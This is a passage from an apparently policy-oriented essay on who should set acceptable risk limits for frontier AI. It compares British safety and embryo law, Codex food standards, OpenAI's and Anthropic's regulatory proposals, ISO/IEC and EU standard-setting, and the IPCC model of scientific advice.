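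It is tempting to split the difference, but there are several ways to do it:

| Method | Result | Against a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two probabilities | About 1 in 3,850 | Fails |
| Take the geometric mean | 1 in 10,000 | Exactly on the limit |
| Average 2,000 and 50,000 | 1 in 26,000 | Passes |

Averaging the probabilities has the best justification, because it gives the overall chance of harm if both experts are equally likely to be right. But someone has to decide whether the experts are equally credible and whether officials should use the average. Other rules are also consistent with the facts. A cautious official could require that even the highest credible estimate stay below the limit, while another could require strong evidence of danger before keeping a useful product from people who want it.

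The political part of the choice is judging how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose, for simplicity, that one of the two experts is exactly right, and let *q* be the probability that it is the worried one. Let *H* be how bad it would be to release a model that breaks the limit, and *B* how bad it would be to block one that meets it. Blocking is the better choice when *q* × *H* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *B*, or equivalently when *q* > *B* / (*B* + *H*). If officials think a wrongful release is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, they should block the model once *q* exceeds 10%, but if they think the two mistakes are equally bad, they should block it only above 50%. Experts can help to estimate *q*, but officials have to judge how *H* compares with *B*, because no experiment can measure that. More testing might narrow the experts' disagreement, but it would also delay the model's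 benefits, so deciding whether to wait requires the same kind of judgment.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, has published limits of this kind. It did so for nuclear power stations in 1988, after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor recommended it, and for risks in general in 2001, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. That document treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable except in exceptional circumstances. It treats a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In between, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

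The middle band would help with the illustrative model, where experts disagree about the risk. Even the lowest expert estimate, 1 in 50,000, is well above 1 in a million, so under a similar scheme the developer would have to add any reasonably practicable safeguard, whichever expert was right.

However, the British figures do not transfer directly. The limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to one person's chance of dying, while the example concerns a single event that could kill many people. The Executive has a separate guideline for such events, which treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. An engineered pandemic could kill millions. If one that killed ten million people had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, it would cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year, and few voters would consider that limit strict. The risk estimates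 would also be much less reliable than those for reactors, for which engineers have decades of data on how often valves and pumps fail.

Parliament supplied only the phrase "reasonably practicable", and the regulator worked out these numbers and consulted the public. The result seems sensible, but the regulator made a choice about acceptable deaths that Parliament had avoided.

### Embryo research in Britain

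Parliament itself chose the limit on embryo research. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978. The technique left researchers with human embryos outside the body, and no law governed what they could do with them. In 1982 the government asked a committee of 16 people, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to advise it. The members included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and the developmental biologist Anne McLaren.

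In its 1984 report, the committee recommended that the law permit licensed research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation and make any later research a crime. McLaren had explained that the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's axis, appears at about 15 days, and that an embryo can no longer split into twins after that. These facts supported the limit but didn't require it. They wouldn't change the mind of someone who believed that an embryo had full moral status from conception, and three members dissented because they opposed all research on embryos. Warnock accepted that the committee had to choose a line, and she later defended 14 days partly by saying that everyone can count to fourteen.

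In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a private member's bill that would have banned embryo research, and the bill failed only because it ran out of time. While the government hesitated, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body, and scientists and patients campaigned for research into infertility and inherited disease. The government then put two alternative clauses to Parliament, one banning embryo research and one permitting it up to the 14-day limit. Party leaders let members vote as they wished, and in April 1990 the Commons chose to permit it by 364 to 193.

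The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 wrote the 14-day limit into law, with up to ten years in prison for breaking it. It also created a licensing authority to decide on individual projects. The Act bars doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the authority, and people from those professions may fill no more than half of the other seats. The authority can refuse a project that Parliament would allow, but it cannot license one that goes past 14 days.

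The arrangement also survived a legal setback in November 2001, when a High Court judge ruled that the Act did not cover embryos made by cloning. The ruling briefly left human cloning unregulated. Parliament banned reproductive cloning within three weeks, and higher courts later overturned the ruling.

The 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in a laboratory may be the clearest precedent for AI of elected officials deciding the moral question and experts applying the answer. It had two advantages that AI regulators will lack. First, anyone can check a limit in days. The closest equivalent in AI is a limit on the computing used to train a model, and Anthropic's framework would apply only to developers whose models need more than 10^25 training operations. But Anthropic expects that the computing needed for a dangerous model may fall, in which case the threshold would miss some of the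 models it was meant to cover. Second, the 14-day limit was easy to obey because nobody could keep human embryos alive in a laboratory for that long until about 2016, whereas a capability threshold might stop a company from selling a finished product.

The process also took six years from report to law. Frontier models go out of date much faster than that, so an AI regulator would need something like the voluntary licensing body in the meantime.

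### Food standards and the ractopamine vote

Because food crosses borders, an international commission, the Codex Alimentarius, has written standards for it since 1963 under two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization. Separate committees of scientists assess the risks. Governments then decide on the standard, normally by consensus. If they have to vote, each country has one vote and a simple majority wins.

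Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle grow leaner. The United States allows it, while the European Union and China ban it. The expert committee based its safe dose on a study of six healthy young men. It took the highest dose that had no effect on them and divided it by 50 to allow for differences between people and for the limited data. It then calculated how much residue meat could safely contain. The EU's food safety agency reviewed the same study in 2009 and concluded that six volunteers were too few to set any safe dose. The two groups disagreed about how much evidence is enough, as Rudner would have predicted, and neither had misread the data.

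For years the commission could not agree on the proposed limits. Opponents raised animal welfare and consumers' wishes as well as safety, while supporters said the scientists had done their work and the commission should respect it. In July 2012 the commission adopted the limits in a secret ballot, by 69 votes to 67 with 7 abstentions.

Codex standards are voluntary, but a World Trade Organization agreement from 1995 gives them legal weight. Food rules that follow Codex are presumed lawful, and a country that wants stricter rules must justify them with a scientific risk assessment. In 1998, the EU lost a case over its ban on hormone-treated beef because it had no adequate assessment. After the ractopamine vote, which passed by a majority of two, the countries that banned the drug had to worry about a similar challenge, but the EU and China kept their bans.

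Codex's division of labour is sound in principle. Scientists assess the risks, and governments answer for the decision. The problem comes from trade law. Nearly half of the voting governments rejected the limits, some for reasons that a risk assessment can't address, but their main defence under trade law was a scientific assessment. If countries ever attach trade rules to an AI safety standard, those that accept less risk will want the right to set stricter rules without having to justify them scientifically. They might also want adoption to require more than a simple majority.

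### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes a US federal law that would divide the work between Congress and CAISI. Congress would first make CAISI permanent and give it money, hiring powers and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had the capacity, the law would require developers to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release.

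CAISI would test what a model can do, check its safeguards and recommend changes, but its role is "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to deploy the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) argues that highly technical reviews belong with federal experts instead of the states. Under the blueprint, elected officials would set the general framework and CAISI would assess the risk of each model, but the company would decide whether that risk was acceptable. In the 1983 distinction between assessing and managing risk, the company would therefore be the risk manager. That fits badly with OpenAI's own principle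 that democratic governments should make such decisions. The British embryo authority, by contrast, can refuse a licence.

Khan (2026), writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, goes through the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which borrows the blueprint's title. She argues that the "mandatory" evaluation is close to advisory, and that CAISI would in practice be a well-funded team of government testers with a disclosure rule. A developer that ignored a warning would face bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. Khan thinks this is workable for most risks but weakest for catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack.

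She also objects to the deadline because it would let models through untested when CAISI was overloaded, and she suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. This seems clearly right. An extension with a fixed end would still give companies the protection they need from an agency that stalls, while the blueprint's automatic permission gives anyone who wants weak oversight a reason to keep CAISI underfunded.

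Other problems in Khan's reading concern the mandate and the drafting:

- OpenAI doesn't define "severe risk", although the duties on evaluation and liability and the protection for whistleblowers all depend on it. Khan points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.
- CAISI would develop its methods together with the developers and rely partly on their measurements. Whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous, so Khan wants published methods, independent validation, and a public body with the final say over the text.
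- The blueprint leaves out the procedure that American agencies follow when they change binding rules, in which they publish a draft, take comments from the public and give reasons.
- If Congress overrode state laws, as OpenAI wants, before CAISI had working tests, there would be a period with no effective rules at all.

OpenAI wants regular reviews in addition to CAISI's tests. Khan also questions why private assessors, whom the developers would pay, should carry out these reviews. With only about five frontier developers, the government could do the work itself.

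The newsletter writer thezvi was kinder. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, he called the blueprint "a highly reasonable document" and a serious starting point, though he worried that Congress would water it down or that the government would not enforce it. He quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser on AI to the Trump administration, who approved of having a civilian agency do mostly unclassified testing because this would keep the tests from turning into a licensing system. Licensing gives officials the power to favour some companies and punish others, which is a plausible concern in Washington in 2026.

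But thezvi also expected the government to step in if an evaluation came back "flashing red", whether or not a law authorised it. On 12 June it did step in, though over a model that was already on sale. The Commerce Department believed that someone had found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, and its order on foreign access led Anthropic to withdraw that model and Mythos 5. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a government willing to shut down a released model with no binding framework or clear process for doing so. CAISI appears to have tested the model days earlier, but Transformer reports that its findings had little influence and that the outcome depended on a struggle between people the president listened to.

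This weakens the case for an evaluator that cannot block models. The law did not provide for blocking models, but the government blocked one anyway. Because of that gap in the law, the government acted without published criteria, and Anthropic had no obvious route of appeal.

Anthropic had published its own framework two days before the order. It offers lawmakers a range of options for letting an agency fine a developer, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, the agency might have to go to court first, and it could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or inadequate access for an evaluator. The list also includes a finding that a model poses "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", but that finding would have to come from the developer's own risk assessment or an independent evaluator, not from the agency.

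These limits would make political favouritism harder, but they would also, oddly, leave a political judgment to evaluators. Anthropic gives no figure for "significant", so an evaluator would have to decide whether 1 in 2,000 is significant and 1 in 50,000 is not. Congress could solve this by setting the number, or at least a rule for what to do when estimates fall on both sides of it.

### What has happened to CAISI

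Either plan needs a trusted expert body, but CAISI has become less independent since OpenAI proposed to build on it. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, so it cannot currently inform the public, which is the function OpenAI's blueprint relies on most. CNN reports that CAISI has roughly 30 staff and a budget of less than $15 million a year, and that some officials would prefer to route testing through the National Security Agency, whose secrecy rules could complicate the work.

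By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. Two former officials said that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information, reports that the administration planned to move three senior officials there. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more money and influence, which could happen even if the critics are right.

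A firm legal mandate would help. In June a House committee advanced a bill to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer says the bill would raise the center's funding to $20 million, while a broader draft law would have authorised $100 million. But in September Congress still had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports.

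### How much power experts should have

People who want experts to have more power usually argue first that experts work faster and know more. A legislature that needs six years to fix a limit can't rewrite a weapons test every few months, and most of its members couldn't tell whether the new version was better. Experts with secure jobs also have less reason than politicians to reward a donor or punish a company they dislike, and the June order strongly supports that argument.

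The case for leaving decisions to elected officials rests on consent and accountability. The people who would bear a risk ought to have a say in whether to take it, and they can vote out politicians but cannot vote out experts. Someone who has chosen a career in AI, whether to build it or to warn about it, may also weigh its benefits and dangers quite differently from a nurse or a farmer. And politicians who delegate too much can blame the experts when something goes wrong, leaving voters unable to hold anyone accountable.

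Separating the decisions by how quickly they need to change resolves part of this disagreement. The public's willingness to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk does not change with each new model, so a legislature has time to debate it, perhaps with help from a citizens' assembly. Experts can then revise the tests for each new model without reopening the debate over how much risk is tolerable.

Decisions are hardest when, as in the worked example, credible estimates fall on both sides of the limit and a company is waiting for an answer. For these cases, the law could require the expert body to refuse permission by default if the highest credible estimate exceeds the limit, and allow a minister to overrule it only by publishing the reasons. The experts could then act quickly, and a politician who wanted to take the extra risk would have to say so in public. The experts would still have considerable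 influence because they would decide which estimates are credible, so the law would need to let outsiders challenge that judgment too.

In an emergency, politicians might need the power to act before experts have finished their work. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. This kind of power is easier to defend if it expires after a few days unless an expert body or a court confirms that the danger is real.

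## How a technical standard is written and gains legal force

Governments that need measurable requirements often rely on private standards organisations to write them. These organisations bring together experts from companies, universities and government, and sell the standards they agree on. The two main international ones are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic technology. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 1/SC 42, wrote ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that OpenAI's governance framework draws on.

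The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, one for each country. Some are government agencies and others, such as the American National Standards Institute, are private associations. A national body that wants a say at every stage joins a committee as a participating member. The others can vote on the last two drafts.

### From proposal to publication

A standard begins as a proposal, usually from a national body. Under the procedural rules of ISO/IEC (2026), two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve it. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of them must also promise to send experts, which stops the committee from starting work that nobody intends to do.

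A working group of experts then writes the text. National bodies appoint most of these experts, but the experts sit "in a personal capacity" and represent neither their country nor their employer. Acting independently is hard when an employer pays for the expert's time.

Once the group agrees on a draft, national bodies comment on it, and the committee must respond to every comment. The chair decides whether the members have reached consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition from "any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leaders decide case by case which interests are important, and even sustained opposition is not a veto. The draft then goes through two rounds of formal voting.

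| Stage | What happens | Time for votes or comments | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members decide whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it | Two-thirds of those voting, and experts from at least five members |
| Working draft | Experts write the text | No fixed period | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment | 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus, as the chair judges it |
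| Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | All national bodies vote | 6 weeks | The same two thresholds |

The second threshold can matter more than the first. Suppose 40 participating members vote on a draft, 28 in favour and 12 against. Its 70% support meets the first threshold, but if no other country votes, 30% of all votes are against and the draft fails. If ten countries that had no part in the drafting also vote in favour, the share against falls to 24% and the draft passes.

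Abstentions do not count, and neither do votes against a draft that come without technical comments. This rule makes sense for screw threads but less sense for the biological weapons test, because a government that thought the pass mark accepted too much risk would have to present its objection as a technical one for its vote to count.

In the ordinary procedure, the voting and comment periods add up to at least 38 weeks, not including the time needed to write the draft. ISO/IEC cancel a project that has not reached the final vote after 36 months, though they can extend this deadline once by up to a year. A committee can shorten the process by leaving out the comment round, and it can skip the final vote if the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes. For a subject that is still developing, it can publish a Technical Specification, which needs a two-thirds majority in a single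 eight-week ballot once the text is ready. A Technical Specification would probably work better than a full standard for a weapons test that has to change with each generation of models.

Even the last steps in producing a standard can be slow, as they were for ISO/IEC 42001. The British public had until 2 January 2023 to comment on the enquiry draft, according to the AI Standards Hub. The final vote ran from 6 October to 1 December that year, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), and ISO and IEC published the standard on 18 December. OpenAI released ChatGPT about a month before the British comment period closed, so the experts must have written most of the standard before the public had used a modern chatbot.

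### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO (2023) sells the standard for 225 Swiss francs. India adopted it unchanged as a national standard, published by the Bureau of Indian Standards as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

A company that follows the standard must adopt a policy on AI, give named roles responsibility for it, and assess the risks of its systems at planned intervals. It must also assess how each system could affect individuals and society, including through "foreseeable misuse". It must keep records, carry out internal audits and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, such as a way for people to report concerns, logs of what a system does, and a plan for telling users about incidents. The company can leave out any control if it justifies the omission in writing.

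ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, so it sets no limit on risk. The company sets its own criteria for "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks", and its managers approve whatever risk remains after the controls are in place. A frontier developer would have to consider that someone might use its model to make a biological weapon, decide how much help from the model would be too much, and document the decision.

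The standard sets no limit partly because it applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, and no single limit could suit both a frontier laboratory and a hospital that buys scheduling software.

### How a voluntary text acquires force

A standard gains legal force most directly when a law refers to it, as California's AB 1864 would do for DNA screening. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation themselves and were otherwise following a recognised framework, and it named ISO/IEC 42001. Legislators also have to choose which edition to refer to. A law that names a dated edition can become obsolete, but if it refers to the latest edition, a private committee can change what the law requires without a vote in the legislature.

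Governments can also make meeting a standard a condition of their contracts. Since 2014 the British government has required suppliers on many contracts involving personal or sensitive information to hold a certificate under Cyber Essentials, an otherwise voluntary scheme for basic computer security. Purchasing rules like this need no new law, but they affect only developers that want the contract.

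Trade law also encourages governments to adopt international standards. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, requires governments to base binding product rules on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim such as safety. A safety rule that follows the international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless someone proves otherwise. In 2002, the EU lost a case under this agreement over its rule that only one species of fish could be sold as sardines. Peru, which catches another species, relied on a Codex standard that allowed both to be sold as sardines with suitable labels.

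The agreement gives countries more freedom than the food rules behind the ractopamine dispute. A country that wants stricter protection does not have to justify it with a scientific risk assessment, and can argue that the international standard would not give the protection it has chosen.

A standard with foreign supporters does not always count as international. In a 2012 dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the WTO's appeal judges held that an international standard must come from a body open to all WTO members. The arrangement in that case did not qualify because it admitted new countries only by invitation. ISO and IEC should pass this test. The US-led body that Hassabis proposed would probably fail if it admitted only democracies, as would a body that the frontier companies ran for themselves.

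It is uncertain how far these rules apply to frontier models. The agreement covers products, but a model that people use over the internet may be a service, and the WTO's rules on standards for services are looser. The WTO's appeals body has also had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that loses a dispute can often block the ruling by appealing.

### The European Union's two layers

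The EU has the most developed system for turning standards into law. Since 1985, many of its product laws have set out essential requirements and left the technical detail to European standards organisations. The AI Act uses this system for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, assess credit or assist the police. For example, it requires these systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" but does not specify that level.

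JTC 21, a joint committee that two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in June 2021, writes the detailed standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first sends the organisations a formal request. It sent one for AI in 2023 and an amended one in 2025. The committee then drafts a standard and puts it out for public enquiry, and the national members approve it. Finally, the Commission checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

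That reference gives the standard its legal effect, a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must show in another way that it complies. Most companies will prefer the presumption, so following the standard becomes the normal way to comply with the law.

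An international standard does not automatically satisfy the EU's AI Act. The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system, because the standard and the Act have different objectives and define "risk" differently. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, while the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Another country could in principle complain that the EU had ignored an international standard, but a difference in purpose is the kind of reason that trade law accepts.

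JTC 21 therefore wrote its own quality management standard, EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC have also adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but a company certified to that standard could still have to show separately that it meets the AI Act.

### Late standards and a postponed law

The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the standards were not ready. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. A year later it told the Ombudsman that it was "aware and concerned by the delay".

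One draft, on how AI systems should log their activity, was due to enter public enquiry on 12 February 2025 but did so on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months late. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18229-1*, lists a forecast publication date of 30 May 2027. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for enquiry only in May 2026.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the development of standards. A draft that passed its public enquiry could skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next edition, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They called the measure exceptional and temporary. If someone finds a serious flaw during the enquiry, however, companies might have to follow the flawed version until a new one is ready.

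EN 18286 seems to have gone through a formal vote anyway, which closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July, more than three years after the Commission's first request. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published standards and related documents from JTC 21 and 35 in development. The published ones include competence requirements for professional AI ethicists.

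EU lawmakers responded by postponing the deadlines. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. The rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports, and to AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery from 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one reason for the delay was to make sure companies had the necessary standards and guidelines before the rules applied.

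If the logging standard appears on schedule, about six months will remain for the Commission to assess it and for companies to put it into practice, which leaves little room for another delay.

Elected politicians approved the postponement, but the committee's delay had left them to choose between waiting and enforcing vague requirements without the promised detail. When a law depends on a private committee, slow work by the committee can delay protections that a parliament has already voted for, even if nobody planned it. The AI Act allows the Commission to write substitute rules, called common specifications. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

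### A faster route for general-purpose models

None of these standards would contain the biological weapons test, because the AI Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models. Those rules began to apply on 2 August 2025, long before JTC 21 could have written a suitable standard, so the Act provided for a code of practice in the meantime.

The Commission's AI Office organised the work, and 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part. They first met on 30 September 2024. The experts produced drafts in November, December and March, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline.

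The Code was faster mainly because a small group wrote it and did not need the votes of national delegations. Participants could comment, but the chairs decided what to change. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. These workshops helped in drafting workable rules, but they gave the companies that would have to follow the Code a kind of access most other participants lacked.

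Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among those that signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has the same duties under the Act, but must show in some other way that it meets them.

The safety chapter applies to the most capable models and comes much closer to the weapons test than ISO/IEC 42001 does. Every signatory must assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must define levels of risk in advance, test their models against them, and report serious incidents within deadlines of 2 to 15 days. However, each developer still proposes its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. Having to justify those criteria to the AI Office is a real improvement on a private decision by managers, but the Code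 sets no common limit.

The Code also has less legal weight than a harmonised standard, which is a standard the Commission has requested to support a law. Developers can rely on the Code to show that they comply, but signing it does not give them a presumption of conformity. For the first year, the Commission could not fine developers that broke the rules on general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and allow it to demand information, evaluate a model, restrict it or withdraw it from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

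### Who sits on the committees

Good data on committee membership are scarce. The international committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, has more than 800 experts, and about 250 people attend its main meetings, according to its *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024). The plan gives the number of participating countries as 40 in one place and 45 in another, and lists 25 observers. It does not break down the experts by employer.

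By the committee's own count, developing countries make up more than a third of its national bodies. In that count, a country that sends one expert to an occasional meeting counts as much as one that sends fifty to every working group, so the share doesn't measure how much developing countries contribute to the drafts. The United States provides both the committee's secretariat and its chair.

Public-interest groups can join as liaison organisations. ISO lists 26 organisations with the fullest form of liaison, including Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, industry associations and UN agencies. These organisations can propose new standards and appoint experts, but they cannot vote on drafts.

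In Europe, critics and defenders of JTC 21 disagree even about who its members are. The official membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The European Commission says it has no official statistics and relies on a questionnaire that a group within the committee launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts.

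Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on the EU, reached a different conclusion in January 2025, counting slightly more than half of about 140 members as working for companies or consultancies. The official list doesn't give employers, so any outside count depends on looking members up and deciding how to classify them.

The two results may be closer than they look, because both put the committee near an even split. A self-employed consultant could describe herself as "independent" in the questionnaire and appear as a consultant in the campaigners' count. The Commission gives neither a response rate nor a separate figure for civil society, so the questionnaire is weak evidence that public-interest groups are well represented. The campaigners' count is also biased, because the group had already taken a side.

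The number of participants is also a poor measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management standards. The trade unions lead the group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental coalition ECOS mostly follows the work without joining the technical discussions. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000, but these grants cover every field of standardisation. The organisations still struggle with the cost of taking part and the length of the process.

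### Political choices in private committees

Besides objecting to the balance of members, Corporate Europe Observatory pointed out that the committee publishes no minutes or list of participants, even though it writes what will become part of EU law. Its questions are reproduced in the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025). The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that the EU should not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies at all, and that these bodies should not define ethical values or fundamental rights.

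The Commission responds that public authorities control the start and end of the process. It writes the request, and it can refuse to publish a reference to the result. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 without a vote. After publication, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

*James Elliott Construction* (2016) concerned a youth centre in Dublin whose floors cracked because the crushed rock under them contained a mineral that swells. The builder sued the supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice about the European standard for such rock. The Court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it, and that the Court can therefore interpret it. It also stressed the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting of such standards and check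 the result.

*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) began when two non-profit groups asked the Commission for copies of standards that the standards bodies sell, mostly on toy safety. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people need to be able to read the law that applies to them. The ruling covers finished standards. In an April 2026 letter to the Commission, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman pointed out that the ruling did not settle whether the public may also see minutes or the names of participants. The Commission argues that drafts and minutes are not law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

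The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

These controls work well against a committee that departs from the law, but less well when the law itself is vague. The AI Act requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be "judged to be acceptable", and a standard on risk management has to explain how to make that judgment. The Commission can reject a text that contradicts the Act, but it says it has no power to interfere with technical content that meets the law's objectives, so the committee will choose what counts as acceptable.

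BEUC proposes that legislators write laws specific enough to leave standards bodies little discretion. This approach suits value judgments, such as how much more often a hiring system may wrongly reject women than men, but not test methods that need frequent revision.

Corporate Europe Observatory wants standards committees to follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replies that this would exclude the companies that build AI systems and deprive the committees of expertise they need. This is a good argument against excluding experts with conflicts of interest, but not against requiring them to disclose those conflicts. CEN and CENELEC earn money by selling standards, but they could publish a list of each expert's employer without revealing any of the text they sell.

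## How scientific panels advise governments

A scientific panel tells governments what researchers know about a danger and how sure they are. It doesn't decide what developers must do, which is the job of a standards committee. For the biological weapons test, a panel would review the studies on whether AI models help novices with pathogens, explain why some studies disagree, and judge how reliable the results are. Others would set the tasks and the pass mark. The panel assesses risk for many governments at once, and those governments decide how much risk is acceptable.

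A shared scientific assessment helps negotiators because two governments that disagree about the facts can't tell whether they also disagree about values. But governments can ignore a panel that only issues reports. The panel's influence depends largely on how much governments help write the reports and whether anyone has to act on the findings.

### The climate panel

Two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and a bureau that the governments elect chooses the authors from the nominees. The authors review published literature, and the panel does no research itself. They circulate drafts first to other experts, then to both experts and governments. For the 2021 volume on physical science, 234 authors addressed more than 78,000 comments.

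The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. The panel also rates its confidence in a finding by how much evidence supports it and how well the evidence agrees, so a minister can tell an established result from an educated guess.

Each report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a summary for policymakers, which delegates from 195 governments approve line by line with the authors in the room. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, so governments can soften or delete a finding but can't reverse it.

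Approving a report's summary sentence by sentence gives governments a sense of ownership, and a minister can't easily dismiss a result that their own delegates approved. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) credit this political support for the way IPCC findings pass directly into national and international policy. But approval doesn't guarantee later support. In December 2018, two months after governments had approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait stopped a UN climate conference from "welcoming" the report.

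The procedure is also slow, typically taking five to seven years, and it can dilute the findings. Pouget and colleagues mention the accusation that the IPCC has made its predictions too optimistic to reach a compromise. In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed figures from a summary on reducing emissions. The figures grouped countries' emissions by income, and some governments feared that others would use them in negotiations. They remained in the full report, which far fewer politicians read.

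For frontier AI, the delay would probably do more harm than the dilution. The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, according to a study cited by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Even at the slower rate, that length would grow almost 400-fold during a five-year assessment.

### The Montreal Protocol

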